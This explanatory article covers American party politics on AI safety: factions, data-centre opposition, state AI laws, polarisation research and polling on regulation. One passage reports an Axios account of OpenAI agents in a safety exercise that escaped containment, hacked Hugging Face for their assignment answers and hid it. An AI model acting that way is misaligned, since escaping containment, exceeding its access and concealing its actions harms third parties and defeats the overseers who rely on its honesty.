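# Left and right on AI safety: public ownership of AI companies, data-centre bans and the charge of regulatory capture

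## What is the argument about, and who are the sides?

The politics of AI safety is the dispute over what governments should do about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and over who should build, own and supervise it. The worry is that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A few years ago, mostly researchers, executives and philosophers argued about these dangers. By the end of 2026, politicians in both large American parties had included them in their programmes. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, have become unlikely allies against data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

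### The companies and their machines

General-purpose AI performs many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and producing images, where older systems did one. A frontier AI company, or lab, builds the most capable general-purpose systems; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. California's law of September 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It classes a company that trains such models as "large" once its yearly revenue passes $500 million.

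The figure of 10²⁶, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, comes from the number of calculations needed to train a model. During training, a computer runs text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion fragments of text needs roughly 10²⁶. If every person on Earth did one of these calculations a second, the job would take about 400 million years, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Companies finish in a practical amount of time by running hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once.

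People in the field call this computing power "compute". Experiments and abandoned models use many times as much of it as the final training run. After a model is released, each answer to a user takes about 100 trillion calculations.

A data centre is a building that houses computer chips in fridge-sized racks, with the power supply of a small city and machinery to remove the heat. One site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and had cost $35 billion when Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, listed it as the largest known. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* instead ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, first. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. More computing power has so far been accompanied by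 more capable models, which is why some people see a local planning vote as a way to influence the pace of AI itself.

AI models have improved so fast that recent descriptions of them are misleading. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December the strongest agents were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but no agreed test for that exists and he was describing his own product. ChatGPT had about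 a billion weekly users by June 2026, and spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking came to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter. At that scale, AI would have become a political issue even if nobody had feared a catastrophe.

The argument reached the ballot in November 2026, when the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). It is much less clear how far AI moved votes for candidates. Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (cited in Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). Both results can be true if many people care about the subject but very few put it first.

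### Three kinds of concern

Two people who both say that AI worries them may have almost nothing in common, because the worries fall into three kinds.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale. The Californian law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, while some researchers have human extinction in mind. One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person uses the technology to cause destruction. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. The other route is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Axios reported that during an OpenAI safety exercise, more than a thousand of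 the company's agents escaped containment, hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Nothing in that account comes near the Californian threshold, but safety researchers worry about what the same behaviour would do in a more capable system with more at stake.

Present harms are those that AI already causes, or has begun to cause, in ordinary life: lost jobs, chatbots that are bad for children, intrusions on privacy, and discrimination in decisions about people. For example, Flock sells licence-plate cameras that use AI, and critics fear a running record of where every American goes. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, described a populist revolt against the cameras as an offshoot of the two parties' shared anger at data centres.

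Data centres affect their neighbours whatever the computers inside are used for. Residents complain about the water used for cooling, the land taken up and, above all, the price of electricity. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale power prices rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres. Ostrovsky, who reports the figure, adds that retail prices in states with many data centres, including Virginia, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

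These concerns overlap. Bengio and colleagues treat job losses as a risk of advanced AI, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control, but leave bias, privacy and environmental damage to other assessments. An earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* also lists four meanings of "safety". Safety researchers use the word for extinction risk, AI ethicists for bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters for the protection of children. Technology investors on the right consider it a disguise for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

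### Left, right and five camps

In American usage, "the left" roughly means the Democratic Party and its allies, and "the right" means the Republican Party and its allies. The terms combine two scales, which Saunders plots as the axes of a chart in *AIPolitics 18*. The economic scale runs from redistribution to free markets, and the social scale runs from liberal (in America, left of centre) to conservative. In 1960, the two parties' supporters were divided almost entirely by economics, with labour against capital.

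AI fits poorly on the left-right chart, since a voter can be conservative about family and faith and also want the government to rein in large companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, prefer to contrast populism, which distrusts elites, with institutionalism, which defends established institutions. They point out that this division doesn't always hold either, since Trump leads a populist movement but in December 2025 signed an order against state AI laws that pleased few people outside the technology industry. Power in Washington is now split, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*) and Trump remains president for two more years.

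Five camps do most of the arguing about AI, and people drift between them.

The progressive left wants strong public control over large companies and wealth shared more widely. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Sanders accepts that the danger of catastrophe is real, and he adds an older complaint that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding everyone's future. Some on the progressive left also want the public to own stakes in the companies.

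Other critics on the left think talk of catastrophe is hype. They argue that a company warning that its product might end the world is also advertising the product's power, and that the warning draws attention away from discrimination, surveillance and job losses. This dispute is older than the party politics. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people who feared far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day.

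The populist right are conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want to restrain them in the name of workers, families or faith. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida in this camp, and traces its outlook to Christian social thought and the memory of factories lost to globalisation. The camp fears what Bannon calls "technofeudalism", the subjection of ordinary Americans to wealthy technology interests.

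The technology right consists of investors, officials and politicians who favour fast development and light regulation to promote growth, find medical cures and stay ahead of China. Its leading figures include David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen. According to the British magazine Prospect, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" accused people who fear the pace of AI of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering. The American Conservative considers this group the smallest on the right and the one with the most influence over the Trump administration's policy.

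Safety researchers and advocates, as a group, are not aligned with any party. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen names Coefficient Giving, a funder backed mainly by the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as the movement's most influential institution. Safety researchers and advocates disagree about whether to stop frontier development or make it safer from within the labs. In 2026 one of their political networks, Public First, supported candidates of both parties with the help of $40 million from Anthropic, which opponents can cite when they allege regulatory capture.

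Most elected politicians belong to none of these camps. The American Conservative places the overwhelming majority of Republican office-holders in a pro-business middle that usually sides with the technology right but makes small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for their power.

### What "divided" can mean

Issue polarisation is a growing gap between parties, or their supporters, in what they believe or want on one issue. Among voters, the gap on AI in general is tiny. In a poll that GZERO Media cited before the midterms, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

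Researchers call hostile feeling between the parties affective polarisation. They measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards their own side and towards the other, then taking the difference. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), the difference averaged about 47 points among 1,800 Americans, on a scale that conventionally runs to 100. A country's parties can therefore be very hostile to each other while their opinions about AI differ by only one point. Feelings and opinions can also change separately. In the experiment behind *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people discussed politics with a chatbot that broke their expectations about what partisans think. They grew less hostile and saw the parties as closer together, but their own views on the issues did not change.

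Parties can also be divided internally, as both are on AI. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year halt to data centres, while State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, also a Democrat, had called for a three-year halt and is campaigning for a stronger law. On the right, the group Humans First protests against data centres in the name of Trump's voters, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence there. Such divisions can limit issue polarisation, because dissenters in one party often want much the same thing as dissenters in the other.

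### Risk and remedy

The argument is about how dangerous AI is and who should control it. People who agree on one question can still disagree on the other, because estimating the danger takes evidence and forecasts, while deciding who should have control takes a judgement about power and policy.

Senator Sanders and the backers of Public First agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but he would forbid companies to build superintelligence, while they want binding rules for companies that carry on building. People can also agree on a remedy while disagreeing about the risk. A homeowner worried about her electricity bill and a researcher worried about extinction may both sign a petition for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to the building of data centres, even if they disagree about what AI will do. According to The American Conservative, both AI sceptics and AI enthusiasts on the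 right are split over government stakes in AI companies.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, found that people who see AI as riskier, more uncertain and more consequential support safety-oriented regulation more strongly. This is a correlation, and "safety-oriented regulation" is a broad category that could include compulsory testing, liability in court or a licence to operate. How much a person fears AI is a poor guide to which of these would work.

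Much bad argument about AI confuses the power of AI companies with the safety of their systems. A politician who proves that the companies hold too much power has not proved that their systems might escape control. Nationalisation, the transfer of a company to the state, would not by itself make its models safer to run. Similarly, a critic who proves that a company stands to gain from a safety rule has learned about its motives but not about whether the danger is real.

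## What turns a new issue into a partisan one?

When an issue is new, a party's supporters have no party cue, or signal from the party or its leaders about which position to take. This was true of American AI policy for several years. The two chambers of Congress founded AI caucuses in 2017 and 2019, and state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with strong support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how that agreement came about and why it began to weaken. It identifies four possible triggers of party conflict over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area they attach it to.

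### The survey and the four cases

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT was released, so it records what legislators thought when AI mostly meant facial recognition, self-driving cars and social media feeds.

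The researchers combined the survey with four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, examining the votes, hearings and testimony on each. Because they chose only bills that became law, their evidence can show how party conflict shaped those bills, but not how many others it stopped from passing.

In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant gap between the parties, and 96% thought that AI needed careful management. The parties differed more over certain uses of AI, and over how strong the rules should be:

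| Share of state legislators who held each view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data-privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
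| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |

The finding of "no significant gap" is weak evidence of agreement because only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, too few to reliably detect a real difference of 15 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is too large to attribute to chance, but sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. Most of the other Republicans still supported some oversight, with 53% wanting government to monitor AI without formally regulating it and only 8% preferring to let the industry regulate itself.

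### Defining the problem

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment software, which scores defendants to help courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters at first argued that the software could let racial bias into the courts, and the draft required proof that a tool was free of bias. One representative replied that the bias did not exist. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys objected that the bill would delay a needed reform. He said the existing system of cash bail was already unfair to people without money, while the danger from algorithms was theoretical.

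The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies then argued instead that the public should at least be able to see inside the "black box", because nobody outside the companies could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to prove that the tools were free from bias, but kept a rule that opened the tools' documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

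In 2021, Colorado's legislature debated a bill on insurers' use of AI to set prices. The debate stayed focused on discrimination. Legislators disagreed about how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI made it worse, and whether the market or the government should correct it. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators can agree more easily on a problem the technology has created, such as software nobody can inspect, than on an existing partisan dispute such as racial justice, where legislators already had cues from their parties.

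The two states also differed in other ways, which weakens the contrast as evidence for this. Republicans controlled Idaho's legislature and a Republican sponsored the bill there, while Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature. The businesses that turned up in Idaho wanted a law, while those in Colorado opposed one. When the Idaho bill's supporters changed their argument, they also settled for a weaker law, one that opens documents to the public instead of requiring proof of fairness. Some Republicans may have voted for the final bill because it did less, rather than because of its new description.

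### Choosing the policy tool

In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a bill that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and get their consent. Both parties supported it, and one Republican called it a good "personal protection bill". Two years later, legislators debated an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to a state department if they relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican who supported it described it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

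The amendment both raised the issue of race and added a burden on business, so we can't tell which lost those votes. The survey gives separate evidence that the choice of policy tool matters. In it, 45% of legislators supported compulsory risk assessments for some AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. But support for increasing the government's own AI staff and expertise was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. That complicates safety policy, because a government without expertise has to rely on a company's own account of what its assessment found.

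Jacobson and colleagues suspect that much of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats could accept a notice to job applicants as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans could accept it as a way to avoid them. Such agreement lasts only until someone proposes the stronger rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried at the time that a notice would do nothing about discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software.

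### Who speaks for and against

Legislators in the survey ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest party difference in the rankings. On ethical and social questions, though, both parties ranked academics second on average.

Two Colorado hearings, a year apart, fit this pattern. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 insurance bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A legislator could have guessed the parties' positions from the witness list without knowing anything about AI.

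In 2022 the legislature considered a bill to pause police and school purchases of facial recognition and set rules for its use. This was stronger regulation than the insurance law, which required insurers to test themselves and report the results. Six academics supported the bill, and only two witnesses testified against it, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. A representative of the state's police chiefs also favoured a pause until there were rules. The bill passed with some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The stronger measure won more support across the parties, so the strength of a rule can't be the only thing that sets off party conflict.

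Business can also push Republicans towards regulation. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped to draft Idaho's law. Its members earn money when courts require bail, and risk-assessment software could help courts release people without it. Established industries that AI disrupts often have better lobbyists than the new companies disrupting them, which made this kind of alliance possible. Jacobson and colleagues expect such alliances to become rarer as AI developers learn to lobby and the older industries adapt or disappear.

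### Subsystem shopping

Political scientists call an established area of policy, such as education or criminal justice, a policy subsystem. Each has regular participants, an accepted description of the problem and favoured remedies, and some have a long history of party conflict. AI could belong to almost any of them. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for attaching an issue to whichever area offers a proposal the best chance. The choice is about what kind of issue people will take the proposal to be, whereas the older term "venue shopping" refers to choosing an institution, such as a friendlier committee.

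Supporters of the Colorado facial recognition bill addressed schools as well as policing, which kept the debate from becoming another fight about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the Idaho bill, because it shifted the dispute from criminal justice to how government uses computers.

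Someone who campaigns about electricity prices because they want to slow frontier AI is doing much the same thing. The tactic can build a broad coalition, but if a developer offers to pay for its own power plant, some of the coalition will have got what they wanted.

### Disliking the remedy, doubting the problem

A theory from psychology may explain why ordinary people come to disagree about the facts. Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that people who dislike the proposed remedy for a problem become more sceptical that the problem exists.

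Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy response. When the response was a carbon tax or other government regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55% did. The proposed policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. But liberals showed a similar pattern on crime, as people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

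The 33-point effect among Republicans is probably an overestimate. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and small samples often exaggerate effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. The megastudy, which Campbell co-wrote, found that six of the messages changed several attitudes, but by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and that their persuasiveness varied little between the parties. It would be unwise to expect free-market descriptions of AI safety to convert many conservatives.

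A single message has a weak effect compared with years of hearing a problem and a remedy mentioned together. Campbell and another behavioural scientist, Adrienne Kafka, think this repeated pairing can divide people over whether an issue deserves attention at all. Outrage Overload's *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About* gives their example of Covid-19, on which people broadly agreed until masks and shutdowns became the response. They also describe an opposite effect, "solution attraction", in which people who love a remedy insist that the problem is enormous.

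Both effects are easy to imagine with AI. Whether or not the systems are dangerous, a libertarian who hears about catastrophic risk only from people who want a federal licensing agency has a reason to doubt the risk, and a socialist who already wants to nationalise large companies has a reason to believe in it.

### Old divisions or a new one?

The political scientist Kyle Saunders's absorption thesis, restated in *AIPolitics 19*, is that AI "will activate familiar" divides rather than create new ones, much as trade and immigration did. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier described something similar in October 2025, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025). They saw Republicans, following the Trump administration, casting doubt on any regulation of the industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and resistance to corporate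 power. These were roughly the positions each party had long taken on technology.

In the previous essay in his series, however, Saunders wrote that AI "has bisected" the existing party divide, with supporters and opponents in both parties. The economist Arnold Kling objected in *Comments on Kyle Saunders* that this made AI sound far more important than it was. In his view, only the hard core of college-educated Democrats cares much about AI, because it threatens the value of their degrees. He sees their hostility as just another part of what he calls the "Omnicause", a bundle of activist positions that includes opposition to Trump and to Israel. He predicts that anyone who speaks up for AI at the 2028 Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall". He thinks most Republicans do not feel strongly either way.

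Saunders largely conceded the point about voters and defended his claim of a new division only among elites, by which he means donors, staff, officials and other people who make policy. For example, Senator Sanders and the technology investor Reid Hoffman both oppose Trump but disagree sharply about AI. The older quarrel between pro-business and pro-labour Democrats stayed inside one party, whereas some of the labour left and the populist right are on the same side on AI.

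Kling's explanation for Democratic hostility to AI doesn't fit some of the evidence well. Saunders points out that older Democrats account for more of the hostility than younger Democrats with degrees, who presumably have more of their careers left to lose. Democrats also use AI more at work. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% used it frequently, compared with 25% of Republicans. *The Politics of AI* attributes this gap mainly to education and occupation, and the gap is no longer statistically significant after accounting for education. People can resent a tool they use every day, so these figures don't refute Kling, but they make it harder to believe that educated people simply reject AI.

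Kling also underrates anger on the right. Voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out half their city council over a data centre, and Saunders argues that the anger about who pays for such buildings has been more rural and Republican than urban and Democratic. He thinks a dispute among elites could reach the whole electorate in two ways, through this anger or through a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI. He says that if either happens and voters still have not sorted themselves by their views on AI within an election or two, he will have mistaken a quarrel among donors for a realignment.

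It also matters whether politicians or voters move first. On one account, the parties divided over race after 1964 because politicians took up positions and voters followed. Saunders and his colleague Alan Abramowitz have argued that voters contributed at least as much to the divide, because once the parties had made their differences clear, people moved to the party that matched their existing beliefs. If the first account applies to AI, a few leaders could settle each party's position, but if the second does, they will have difficulty imposing a position that clashes with their supporters' other views.

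### The comparison with climate change

Thirty years ago, Republicans and Democrats were similarly concerned about climate change, and now it is one of the most partisan issues in America. People who work on AI safety often fear the same outcome for their issue. The climate debate shows that a policy tool can become the centre of a party conflict. *Polarizing Climate Politics in America* (Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found high polarisation over which policy instrument to use and the federal government's role in regulating carbon dioxide.

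Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation*, compared two explanations of partisan conflict over climate. The intrinsic view is that beliefs about climate have become part of people's political identity, which predicts a steady and lasting rise in polarisation. The instrumental view is that politicians and activists play up their differences when it helps them mobilise supporters, which predicts that polarisation will rise and fall with politics.

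*Up and Down With… Polarisation*, from American University's Dana Fisher, tracked polarisation in debates in Congress and in newspapers in four swing states between 2013 and 2017. Polarisation rose and fell with political events, such as elections and policy battles, and with changes in who was taking part. Outside events, such as natural disasters and global climate talks, were largely irrelevant.

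The finding supports the instrumental view, but the parties had already divided over climate by 2013, so Leifeld and Fisher explain how a conflict behaves once it exists better than how it starts. If AI follows the same pattern, an accident would not divide the parties by itself. Much would depend on whether politicians found it useful to fight about it. A bitter election year would also not necessarily leave the parties permanently further apart.

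The analogy with climate change fails in several places. Cutting carbon emissions threatens a fairly well-defined group of industries, which had most of their political allies in one party. AI sets businesses against each other, as the bail insurers showed, and its critics and backers have allies in both parties. Climate advocates can also appeal to a scientific consensus. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that this was the most effective message for convincing people that the world has warmed. AI researchers have no comparable consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. On the other hand, the remedies for AI are more varied. Someone who hates the idea of a new federal agency may support a lawsuit, a local vote or a ban on chatbots for children, so disliking one remedy gives them less reason to deny the problem.

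### Which triggers had AI met by late 2026?

AI had most clearly met the policy-tool trigger. In 2019, state legislators were arguing about notices to job applicants. By 2026, Senator Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Trump had ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, as Sanders and Schneier describe. These positions are too far apart for a notice or a voluntary standard to satisfy both sides. Even so, the disagreement does not follow party lines. Senator Hawley attacks the technology companies in language close to that of Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Saunders notes that they agree much less about what to do, since Khan fought mergers and Hawley wants to change the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

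The stakeholder trigger had partly taken effect. Jacobson and colleagues report that developers' lobbying has become more coordinated since their case studies. Saunders attributes some of the Democrats' dislike of AI to its best-known figures, among them Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, whom they already regarded as opponents. Democrats can react to those names without having an opinion about the technology. But safety advocates have supported candidates in both parties, and the campaigns against data centres bring together people who would normally avoid each other, so a list of witnesses predicts the vote less well than it did in Colorado in 2021.

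Only some ways of defining the problem had become partisan. Racial bias in algorithms already divided the parties in 2021, but loss of control over AI, harm to children and electricity prices were not tied to either party in the same way. The word "safety", however, was becoming a partisan cue. Vice President JD Vance opened a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Republican official could now associate the term with Democrats, even when it referred to biological weapons.

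AI had not settled into a single area of policy, which was the largest remaining difference from climate change. Politicians were treating it as a matter of energy, jobs, childhood, national security and corporate power at the same time, and the parties' usual approaches vary across these issues. A Republican voter who wanted to know the party's position on AI could hear Trump attack state regulation and Bannon demand restraints on the companies, and would have to choose which of them to follow.

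## How far are voters divided by party?

American voters are less divided by party on AI than on most issues, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranges from 1 to 68 points, depending on the question. Large majorities in both parties want AI to stay under human control. Fewer Republicans than Democrats think this calls for stricter regulation, and the parties are very far apart when a question mentions President Trump.

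### Is one party more worried?

For several years Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI, though the size of the gap depended on the question. In a YouGov survey from August 2023, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to iHeart's *Poll* (2023).

The gap was much wider in the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey about AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited that year. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. GZERO Media cited these figures before the midterms. Concern had fallen among Republicans and risen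 among Democrats, from 31% in 2021, so the parties may have been equally concerned only briefly.

Surveys from 2026 fit that reading. In early May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66% on a similar YouGov question. By late September the gap looked much wider. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A few days earlier, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

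Some of this widening may come from the wording, because "very serious" measures how strongly people feel, which can differ between groups that share a worry. But Republicans also got a new signal from their party's leader that month. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Trump "raged online" against so-called doomers, people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. These polls did not follow the same people over time, so they cannot separate the effect of his attacks from the effect of different questions.

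### When is a gap real?

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) makes the boldest claim of agreement between the parties. The institute, which polls on advanced AI to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June and called the differences between the parties "negligible". For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch.

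The survey has a margin of error of 4.2 points. If the institute repeated it many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 4.2 points of the true figure. That margin applies to the whole sample, though, and each party's figure rests on far fewer people: 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). A gap between two uncertain figures is also less certain than either of them. For 88% and 83%, the standard calculation is:

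1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 362 + 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 339) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

Each term under the root is the uncertainty in one party's figure, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The formula assumes that every respondent counts equally, but the institute gave some people more weight than others to make the sample resemble the electorate, which adds uncertainty. Without weighting, a sample of 1,007 would have a margin of 3.1 points instead of 4.2, so weighting increased the margin by a factor of about 1.36. Multiplying 5.2 by 1.36 gives a margin of about 7 points on the gap. The margin is more than 9 points on questions where about two-thirds of people agree, and about 10 where opinion is evenly split.

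Democrats' true support for an off switch could therefore be anywhere from 12 points higher than Republicans' to 2 points lower. The survey is good evidence that most people in both parties want an off switch, but it gives almost no evidence about which party wants it more. The institute compared the parties on 15 measures, and the only gap larger than its margin of error was on export controls, which had 11 points more support among Republicans. With 15 comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one such gap.

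These calculations also assume a random sample. The institute used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, so the real error could be larger. Random samples also have large margins of error for small groups. In a May poll of 1,117 adults, AP-NORC (2026) gave margins of 5.9 points for Republicans and 5.8 for Democrats, so the margin on any gap between them is about 8 points.

### Agreement on the goal, division over who acts

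*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page September poll of 1,007 likely voters that names no sponsor, found that most people in each party prioritised safety over innovation. They split along party lines over Trump's handling of AI policy, although 42% of Republicans were not sure what they thought of it. Only 28% of Republicans believed that Trump himself put safety first.

Questions about regulation fall in between. Two polls found majorities for more regulation in each party, with gaps between the parties too wide to blame on sampling error. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,330 adult citizens, who were asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. The other, a Reuters/Ipsos poll, asked registered voters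 about stricter regulation and was reported in early October in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

| View | Survey (all 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
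| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos in International Business Times, October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 86% | 18% | 68 |

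The Annenberg researchers stressed how little AI regulation divided the parties, because its 65-point gap on the Harris question was the smallest of the eight policy areas they tested. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. But 65 points is still very large, and a question about two presidential candidates encourages people to answer as partisans. A better sign that the issue is unsettled is that 22% of people in each party thought Harris would have done "about the same" as Trump on AI regulation, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration.

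Trust in regulation also seems to depend on who would be regulating. In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop found the reverse for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Democrats' doubts about US regulation therefore don't simply reflect doubt that any government could regulate AI. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) presents Democrats' greater doubt as a change from earlier years. That fits the change from a Democratic president to Trump, since voters have little reason to trust regulators under the other party's president.

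Democrats and Republicans differ much less over who should act on AI when a question mentions no politician. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. Only 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI, even though Trump had signed an order against state AI laws six months earlier.

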